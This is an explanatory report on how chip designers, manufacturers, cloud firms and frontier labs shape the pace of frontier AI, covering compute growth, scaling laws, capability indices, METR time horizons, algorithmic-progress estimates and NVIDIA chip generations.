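# How Silicon Valley chip and AI firms affect the pace of frontier AI development

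## Which firms are meant, and how is the pace of frontier AI measured?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. In late 2026, these are chiefly OpenAI's GPT-6 series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Companies train them on very large numbers of specialised processors, which a fairly small group of firms designs, manufactures, rents out and runs. Many of the best-known firms have their headquarters in or near Silicon Valley, the technology region south of San Francisco.

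In 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on all frontier labs to join a voluntary slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company NVIDIA, and President Donald Trump disagreed. A voluntary slowdown can work only if these firms control the pace of AI progress, so Amodei's call made the extent of their control a question of safety policy.

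### From chip design to finished model

NVIDIA and AMD, both based in Santa Clara, sell graphics processing units (GPUs), which once mainly drew video-game images and turned out to suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Google designs its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Broadcom, based in Palo Alto, helps Google and other customers turn their designs into chips a factory can make. The designers decide how many operations a chip performs per second, how fast data reaches it, how thousands of chips exchange results, and how often a new generation appears.

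None of the four manufactures its own AI processors. They send their designs to TSMC in Hsinchu, Taiwan, the largest contract chipmaker, which decides how many advanced production lines to build and whose orders to fill first when capacity runs short. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply it with data at high speed. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in Boise, Idaho, make nearly all of it, and they decide how much of their production to switch from ordinary memory to HBM. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) names seven NVIDIA partners for packaging, testing and substrates (the base layer under a chip), in addition to TSMC and the three memory makers.

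The chips then go into data centres. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta), decide how much to spend, where to build and which outside customers get machines. Neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips, make similar decisions on a smaller scale. Frontier labs, at the end of the chain, choose how large a model to train, how to split their machines between research and paying users, and when to release the model. Google is a chip designer, a cloud company and a frontier lab.

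NVIDIA, the leading supplier, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of it, 110% more than the year before. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of that, according to Tom's Hardware, and AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other enterprises bought $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. These were the first results since Huang, a co-founder, left in November 2026. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, presented them as interim chief executive.

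"Silicon Valley" is a loose label for the firms behind frontier AI. The region, which is usually taken to include San Francisco, is home to OpenAI and Anthropic as well as most of the chip design. But the number of processors available in a given year depends heavily on factories in Taiwan and South Korea. Amazon and Microsoft set their data-centre budgets in and around Seattle, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. China has its own frontier-class developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

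### What the chips do

Compute means computing power for developing or running AI. People measure it in chips, electrical power or FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point.

Training compute is used to adjust a model's internal numbers (parameters) until it predicts text or solves problems well, and inference compute is used to run the finished model for users. A common rule of thumb for standard designs is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word fragment) of training data, while inference takes about two per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. By the same rule, inference overtakes training once the model has processed more than three times as many tokens for users as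 it was trained on, which can happen quickly with a popular product.

Labs use experiment compute to test research ideas. It covers small trial models, variants of a method, and failed runs. Better algorithms come from this work, most of which users never see. These uses of compute overlap. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model generates many attempted solutions and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the successful ones, so much of "training" consists of running the model. Since the same chip can usually do all of these jobs, sales figures are weak evidence of how labs divide their machines among them.

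### Three meanings of pace

The pace of frontier AI can refer to how much the best models improve in a year, how often labs release new ones, or how fast compute grows. One of these can increase without the others. A lab can release small upgrades every month, or train a much better model and keep it in-house. It can also double its compute and use all of the increase to serve customers.

NVIDIA's doubling of data-centre revenue is only a rough guide to growth in compute, because a newer chip may perform more operations per dollar, while price rises have the opposite effect. Tom's Hardware reported that NVIDIA plans to revise its prices for its next fiscal year to help cover higher supply costs.

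Measuring improvement is harder, and two gauges dominate the discussion.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. It stops distinguishing the best models once they all score close to full marks, so a chart of progress over several years must link old benchmarks to new ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for this purpose in October 2025, after working with researchers at Google DeepMind. The index uses more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model.

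Epoch's method resembles the scoring of school exams that differ in difficulty. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, and it estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. Two models that took different tests can be compared through other models that took both. The units are arbitrary, so only the gaps between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 points and GPT-5 to 150, according to Globaia, which republishes the data.

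Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models (models that write out long intermediate work before they answer). Fourteen points is slightly more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the speedup to April 2024 and estimated gains of about 8 points a year before it and about 15 after. At the start of September 2026, before the GPT-6 series, Claude Fable 5 had the top score, 162.5.

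The two-year trend in Epoch's index is much more certain than any single ranking. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161.7 is well inside that range, so each model has close to an even chance of ranking above the other. Epoch also refits the whole index as new results come in, which can shift old scores by a few points. It advises caution with anything before 2023, which makes the earlier baseline for any claim of acceleration less reliable.

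In the same data, the pace of releases is only loosely connected to the pace of improvement. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen reasoning models set a new record, about one every seven and a half weeks. Ten came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. But o1 beat the previous record by 6 points, while GPT-5 Pro beat the one before it by 0.3. Releases stayed frequent through the autumn of 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a rival composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November. When Google followed with Gemini 4 Neon, Artificial Analysis (2026) said the company was releasing models more quickly and called the gain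 in intelligence small.

Labs may also have models they have not yet released, which a chart of public models leaves out. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November, according to an Indian Express report on a study by METR, an independent organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems.

### METR's time horizon

METR also produced the other gauge, the 50% time horizon, which has the advantage of a natural unit. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that an AI system is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures task difficulty, though it is easy to misread as the time an AI can work unsupervised. AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

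METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each AI model six times on each task, checks for cheating, and fits a curve for the chance of success against human time. In simplified form the curve is

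p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, b says how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon: at t = h the chance is one half, whatever the value of b. The same curve gives horizons at other levels of reliability. With b = 1, for example, the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is a quarter of h.

The horizons in the table below are the rounded values from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026), and the index scores are from Epoch AI.

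| Model | Released | Epoch index | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 12 hours |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. By November 2026 the doubling time usually cited was four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives this figure.

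Recent readings are very noisy, though. As Lee pointed out, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could establish its upper limit. If GPT-5's three-hour reading is treated as exact, the doubling time over the following six months could be anywhere from about six weeks to eight months. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

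In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, and rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Most of the distance from GPT-4 to o1 in the table lies in that easier range. The chart therefore probably overstates progress in those years and understates how hard later gains have been to make.

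Other critics doubt that the tasks resemble work at all. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are contrived and that the human times come from a very small and biased sample. METR concedes much of the point about realism. Its tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, and its human times are those of a newcomer to a project, who needs longer than someone who knows it. METR also says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work.

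These objections mostly concern the level of the horizon, so the growth rate could still be right. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam disputes the growth rate too. He uses data on how OpenAI and Google staff work with AI to argue that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. That comparison covers only four months at one company, but it is based on real work, unlike the benchmark.

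METR has responded by widening the test. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America, which also reports that some capabilities continue to improve exponentially. Models are weaker at judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The two gauges therefore show fast progress mainly on work that a machine can check.

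### Do the firms set the pace?

Both gauges measure how fast the frontier moves, but not why. The firms may set the pace, in which case the models of 2026 would have arrived a year or more later if NVIDIA had delayed a chip generation or OpenAI had spent half as much. Or the firms may be largely interchangeable, and respond to customer demand, the physical limits on chips, and research ideas that several groups were about to have anyway. Choosing between these explanations requires estimating when the same capability would have appeared without a given firm or decision, which depends on how quickly someone else would have stepped in.

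Reasoning models show how hard it is to tell whether one firm's release speeds up the others. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 135.8 in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, which scored 139.7. The idea may have been ripe and would have surfaced in 2025 without OpenAI, or OpenAI's release may have showed other labs that the approach worked and was worth the money. The dates fit either explanation. The gap between OpenAI and Chinese labs has stayed short since. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, a level that OpenAI's record-setting models had passed by March.

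A supplier's influence also depends on the time scale. Tom's Hardware reported that Kress told investors demand for NVIDIA's products still exceeds supply. During a shortage, a supplier's decision about output changes what labs can build that year, even if rivals would fill the gap over five years. Demand also depends partly on the measurements themselves. According to The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's time-horizon scores, and companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope of keeping the curve going. That spending may help the curve continue as forecast.

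AI itself may now also be speeding up frontier development. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and reported on 5 November 2026 that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express reported that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain this. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that number, so outsiders must rely largely on METR's judgement. Compute still matters, since AI research assistants run on inference compute and testing their ideas requires experiment compute.

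Public scores are roughly consistent with the speed-up at Anthropic. On Epoch AI's index, the company's models gained about 11 points a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.5 that November, and about 23 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The frontier as a whole continued to gain 14 points a year throughout. By that summer, Anthropic's acceleration had moved it from behind the leaders to the front without visibly speeding up the frontier.

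## How much of AI progress comes from computing power?

Chip companies can set the pace of frontier AI only to the extent that computing power drives progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-commissioned expert review, names three inputs to progress: compute, algorithms and data. Researchers often group algorithms and data as "software". The usual calculation attributes roughly half of progress, between 45% and 60%, to compute. But it depends on growth rates that nobody has measured well, and it treats compute and software as separate, although much of the software progress seems to have needed more compute.

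### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is an equation that relates a model's error to the resources its developer spent on training. Researchers find it by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. Their usual measure of error is loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next in a text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version in 2022, and people call it the Chinchilla law after the model the team built to test it:

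L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by too little data.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so with a fixed amount of compute C, a lab can use more parameters only by using less data. The loss L is lowest when N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Hoffmann's team estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28, so both should grow at nearly the same rate. The loss above E then shrinks as C^(−0.154), where 0.154 is αβ/(α+β). Ten times the compute reduces this part of the loss by about 30%, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute.

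The exponent depends on the data and on how a lab splits text into tokens. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 on their own small models. With that exponent, halving the reducible loss would take about 1,700 times as much compute.

A scaling law predicts the average loss of one training recipe at different sizes. It does not predict when a model will acquire a particular skill, what a different recipe would achieve, or whether a lab can find the money and text for the next step. It can also be wrong outside the range of the experiments. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to add parameters and less of it to train on more data. Gundlach and colleagues recount that later researchers traced the error in this recommendation to the small size of the test models,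 a group of parameters that Kaplan's team had not counted, and a training setting that it had held constant.

Loss also does not directly measure how useful a model is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, finds that capability scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Each doubling of compute therefore adds about the same number of points, however much it costs. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites recent signs of similar patterns in reinforcement learning and inference compute.

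### Effective compute

If a better method lets a lab reach a given capability with a third of the compute, a lab that adopts it and keeps the same chips has in effect tripled its budget. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute accordingly:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain from software

The two factors multiply, so their logarithms add. If training compute grows by a factor g each year and software efficiency by a factor s, compute's share of the growth is

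ln g / (ln g + ln s)

If training compute grows 5x a year and software makes training 3x more efficient each year, effective compute grows 15x a year. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 59% of that growth (ln 5 / ln 15). If software instead makes training 6x more efficient, effective compute grows 30x and compute's share falls to 47%. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by the Oxford research group Forethought, assumes in its simulation that compute and software contribute equally.

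### How well do researchers know the two growth rates?

Growth in training compute is easier to estimate than software progress. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. If software progress is 3x a year, compute's share of total progress varies only from 56% to 62% across that interval. The largest training run Epoch lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

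Labs achieved this growth by using more chips at once, buying better chips and running them for longer. Training time is close to its limit. Epoch AI found that it has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. On the current trend, runs would reach that length around 2027. If they then stopped getting longer, growth of 5x a year would drop to about 3.6x unless labs compensated with more or better chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* adds that continued scaling would require the whole industry to build compute faster, when its capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

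Software progress is much harder to measure. The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which covers pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models and concluded that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell to about a third each year. The table compares this with later estimates and shows compute's share of progress if training compute grows 5x a year.

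| Estimate | What it measures | Software gain a year | Compute's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3x (1.5x to 64x) | 59% (28% to 80%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models at the capability frontier | 6x (1x to 50x) | 47% (29% to 100%) |
| Epoch AI newsletter | Best guess for all training | 10x (2x to 50x) | 41% (29% to 70%) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with existing models | 20x (2x to 200x) | 35% (23% to 70%) |

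The 2024 study assumed that software quality depended only on the date, so that every lab had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could badly distort the result. According to Epoch's newsletter, whose author worked on the study, true growth could be up to nine times slower.

For the 2025 estimate, Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in each family share a recipe, so comparing them shows the effect of compute alone. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points on the paper's original scale. Frontier models gained about 0.55 points a year. After the researchers subtracted the effect of growing compute, about 0.30 points a year remained, equivalent to multiplying compute by roughly 6 each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

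Software here means whatever compute does not explain, much as economists treat technology as the part of growth left over after labour and capital. It includes better data and running a model for longer before it answers. The estimate also depends heavily on which model family is used. The original LLaMA models give 5x a year, LLaMA 2 gives 4x and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20x, and the researchers do not know why the last is so much higher.

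The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns of catastrophic risks from AI. Unlike the other estimates, it measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The paper identifies the least compute that any model had used to reach each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, then fits a line to the decline over time. The compute needed fell by a weighted average of about 60x a year, with a median of 16x. Based on these results and earlier studies, the paper settles on an estimate of 20x a year.

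Unlike a leader, followers know that the capability is possible and can train on the output of the model they are chasing. The individual lines are also erratic, ranging from about 2x a year at one score to about 30,000x at another. In the discussion under the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of compute for their ability, made later models look efficient. When the author left both out, the average fell to 44x but the median stayed at 16x. The median still describes how fast capabilities spread, so the 35% in the table probably understates compute's share at the frontier.

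OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch calculates that this single comparison implies training efficiency gains of 2x to 5x a year, which is a middle estimate. Gains of several times a year therefore look plausible, but the data don't show whether compute has contributed somewhat more or somewhat less than half of AI progress.

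### Gains that appear only at scale

The calculation also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every model size. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing known improvements from a small modern model, one at a time and together, and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. The separate effects multiplied to a gain of 21.7x over the older design, but the measured combined gain was 7.9x. Even after they allowed for better data and other changes they could not test, the total stayed below 100x, whereas the 2024 study implied about 22,000x over roughly a decade.

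Researchers trained LSTMs and transformers, the design that replaced them after 2017, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. To match the transformer's loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute at a fairly high loss and 29 times as much at a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. Switching from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's advice on balancing model size and training data multiplies the gain by 3.7, and everything else they measured multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that total comes from the switch to transformers and the change in training advice, the two improvements whose benefits grow with scale.

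Gundlach and colleagues use a compute growth rate of 4.1x a year for notable models, and their total for algorithmic gains works out to 2.1x a year. By the standard formula, compute accounts for 66% of progress. If every gain from the two scale-dependent changes is also attributed to compute, its share rises to 96%. That figure is too high, because someone had to invent the transformer and it already helped at small sizes. But if labs had kept their compute budgets at 2017 levels, most of the algorithmic progress measured since then would never have appeared.

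The evidence for such a large effect is limited. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, according to Epoch's newsletter, so the researchers extrapolated their curves by about five orders of magnitude. Better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap. When the researchers raised or lowered the difference between the two exponents by 25%, the scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, though the exact multiples changed. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and everything else labs have introduced since 2023.

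Data may explain much of the remainder. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved 10x a year, the later model should be about a million times more efficient. Epoch's newsletter considers that implausible for two such similar designs. Epoch suggests that most of the gain came from replacing raw web text with filtered text, model-written text, and tasks that specialists built for training. Capabilities also improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

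Some of this better data is produced using compute. In an early example of distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, researchers built DistilBERT with 3% of the compute used to train the original BERT and kept 97% of its ability. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT. Similarly, when a lab uses a large model to write training material for a smaller one, standard figures for the smaller model's training compute are lower as a result but leave out the large model's compute.

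### Experiments use most of the compute

Training-compute figures normally count only the final run, the one that produces the released model. Epoch AI estimates that final runs accounted for about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. The $5 billion is also an estimate, based on press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which put research compute at $2 billion. It estimated the cost of the final runs from their size and the rental price of chips.

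About $4.5 billion, two thirds of OpenAI's compute spending that year, therefore went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models the company never released. The estimate is rough. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive model, Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which gives a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even the highest figure would be only a quarter of the R&D total.

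Other companies show a similar pattern. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers and found that final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Final runs' share of computing operations is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

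The usual way of dividing AI progress between computing power and software counts all the results of finding and testing ideas as software. Yet OpenAI spent about nine times as much on compute for this research as on the runs that applied the ideas. Small experiments can't always replace large ones. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Training a model the size of GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time.

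More or better researchers might make up for scarce compute by choosing their experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this is possible, a question that has become more pressing as AI systems take on research work. They treat research effort F as a product of compute K and labour L:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

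The weight γ represents the importance of compute, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can compensate for fixed compute. If σ is below 1, fixed compute limits F no matter how much labour is added. For example, with σ = 0.5, γ = 0.5 and both inputs starting at 1, even an unlimited supply of researchers could only double F.

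Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, a measure of how easily labour and compute can replace each other in AI research, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their budgets between 2014 and 2024. When they measured compute in operations, they got 2.58, which means that labour replaces compute easily. They got −0.10 when they instead measured compute as the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model that a lab could run. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

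The results differ because the price of compute relative to wages moved in opposite directions under the two definitions. The cost of an operation fell steeply relative to wages, and labs shifted their spending towards compute, as we would expect if compute could replace labour. But frontier models grew so fast that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments.

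Neither estimate is very reliable. Both use only 27 observations, and the researchers had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch's breakdown implies that research compute is much larger relative to the final training runs. A wrong ratio would not affect the results if it were constant, because it would drop out of the regression, but a ratio that changed over the decade could bias both estimates. The second version also has training compute on both sides of the equation, which improves the fit whether or not the model is correct. Still, that version matches what researchers like Paino describe, and it is the more plausible guide to work that must be tested near full size.

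*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, experiment compute, training compute and inference compute as separate bottlenecks, any of which could slow research even if the others are plentiful. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI could replace research labour but leaves shortages of training and experiment compute to future work. Forecasts that omit these shortages can overstate how fast software would improve with a fixed stock of chips.

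### GPT-5 and the move to post-training

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a difficult case for the view that AI progress means larger training runs. It probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, put the pre-training that GPT-5 would have needed to continue this pattern at 10²⁷ operations.

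Epoch attributes this to post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when reinforcement learning teaches it to reason through problems. Labs had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Reasoning methods made extra post-training so productive that a lab could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train now costs only $20 million to pre-train and the same $2 million to post-train. The tenfold figure comes from a few benchmarks and varies between them.

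Part of GPT-5's gain over GPT-4.5 came from compute used outside the model's own training. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scores 0.56 points above GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale. If scores rose with training compute at their average rate for Llama models, closing that gap through training compute alone would have taken about 28 times as much. But GPT-5 at high effort is a reasoning model and GPT-4.5 is not, so some of the improvement comes from inference compute used each time someone asks a question. OpenAI's total R&D compute spending was also on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

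Epoch notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of at most about 55% a year. GPT-5 is an extreme example of this pattern. The familiar figure of 5x a year describes the largest training runs, which often did not produce the best models. With growth of 55%, compute's share of progress drops to 29% if software contributes 3x a year, and to 20% if it contributes 6x.

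Estimates of how much compute contributes to AI progress depend heavily on which models are compared. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the best performer in its data for late 2022 to 2023, with GPT-4.5, the best for late 2024 to early 2025. It finds that scaling explains 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later one's. Between the two periods, the top models' training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold. A comparison that ended with GPT-5 would probably attribute much less of the progress to compute, at least if it counted only training compute.

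Labs could not keep getting gains from small amounts of post-training compute indefinitely. Epoch cites an estimate that labs could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would equal it after eight months, and further growth would then require more total compute. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. The returns to later reinforcement learning are much less clear. Epoch's newsletter lists progress in post-training among the field's open problems because labs publish so little about how much compute they use for it.

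### DeepSeek's efficient models

DeepSeek trained V3, the base for its R1 reasoning model, on H800 chips, which NVIDIA made for China to comply with American export rules. An H800 has the same peak speed as an H100 but slower connections to other chips. According to DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024, the final run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The company said this excluded its earlier research and experiments. If its spending pattern resembled those of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the full R&D cost was several times higher.

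DeepSeek's later models continued to use relatively little compute. V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, used about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations by Epoch AI's estimate, less than a hundredth of the total for Grok 4, released that summer. So a lab with limited hardware can get close to the frontier. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* uses V3 to examine whether capabilities can advance while compute stays fixed.

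V3 and R1 are weaker evidence that a lab could lead with so little compute. By the time DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked, and Epoch thinks that training on other models' output may have helped DeepSeek catch up. Followers can also skip experiments whose results the leaders have already revealed. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in the spending data. MiniMax fits the pattern, since it spent a larger share of its R&D compute on final training runs than OpenAI did, and Anthropic says it extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai does not fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's.

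Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest another reason why a leading lab needs more compute than the labs that follow it. A method whose benefits grow with scale can look mediocre in small tests, so someone has to pay for a large run to discover that it works. Once a leader has done so, a lab like DeepSeek can adopt the method without repeating the search. A chip shortage would probably delay new methods at the frontier more than the copying of proven ones.

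## How do better chips from NVIDIA, AMD and others speed up AI development?

Compute accounts for roughly half of AI progress. Better chips account for between a quarter and a half of the growth in compute, depending on whether we measure performance per dollar or per chip. New chips are also slower in tests than their specifications suggest. NVIDIA's Rubin is specified as 3.5 times as fast as the company's 2024 chip at low precision, but it was 1.9 and 2.7 times as fast in two training tests by the cloud company CoreWeave.

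### What changes from one generation to the next

NVIDIA's H100, from the Hopper generation, appeared in 2022. The GB200 and GB300 are Blackwell chips, and Rubin followed in 2026. Rubin GPUs come in a rack called Vera Rubin NVL72, which also holds NVIDIA's Vera processors. The table gives NVIDIA's specifications per GPU, and those for Rubin are as of late October 2026. One PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second.

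| | H100 (2022) | GB200 (2024) | GB300 (2025) | Rubin (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors | 80 billion | 208 billion | 208 billion | 336 billion |
| Peak 16-bit speed | 1 PFLOPS | 2.5 PFLOPS | 2.5 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS |
| Peak 8-bit speed | 2 PFLOPS | 5 PFLOPS | 5 PFLOPS | 17.5 PFLOPS |
| Peak 4-bit speed | none | 10 PFLOPS | 15 PFLOPS | 35 PFLOPS |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
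| GPUs on the fastest links | 8 | 72 | 72 | 72 |

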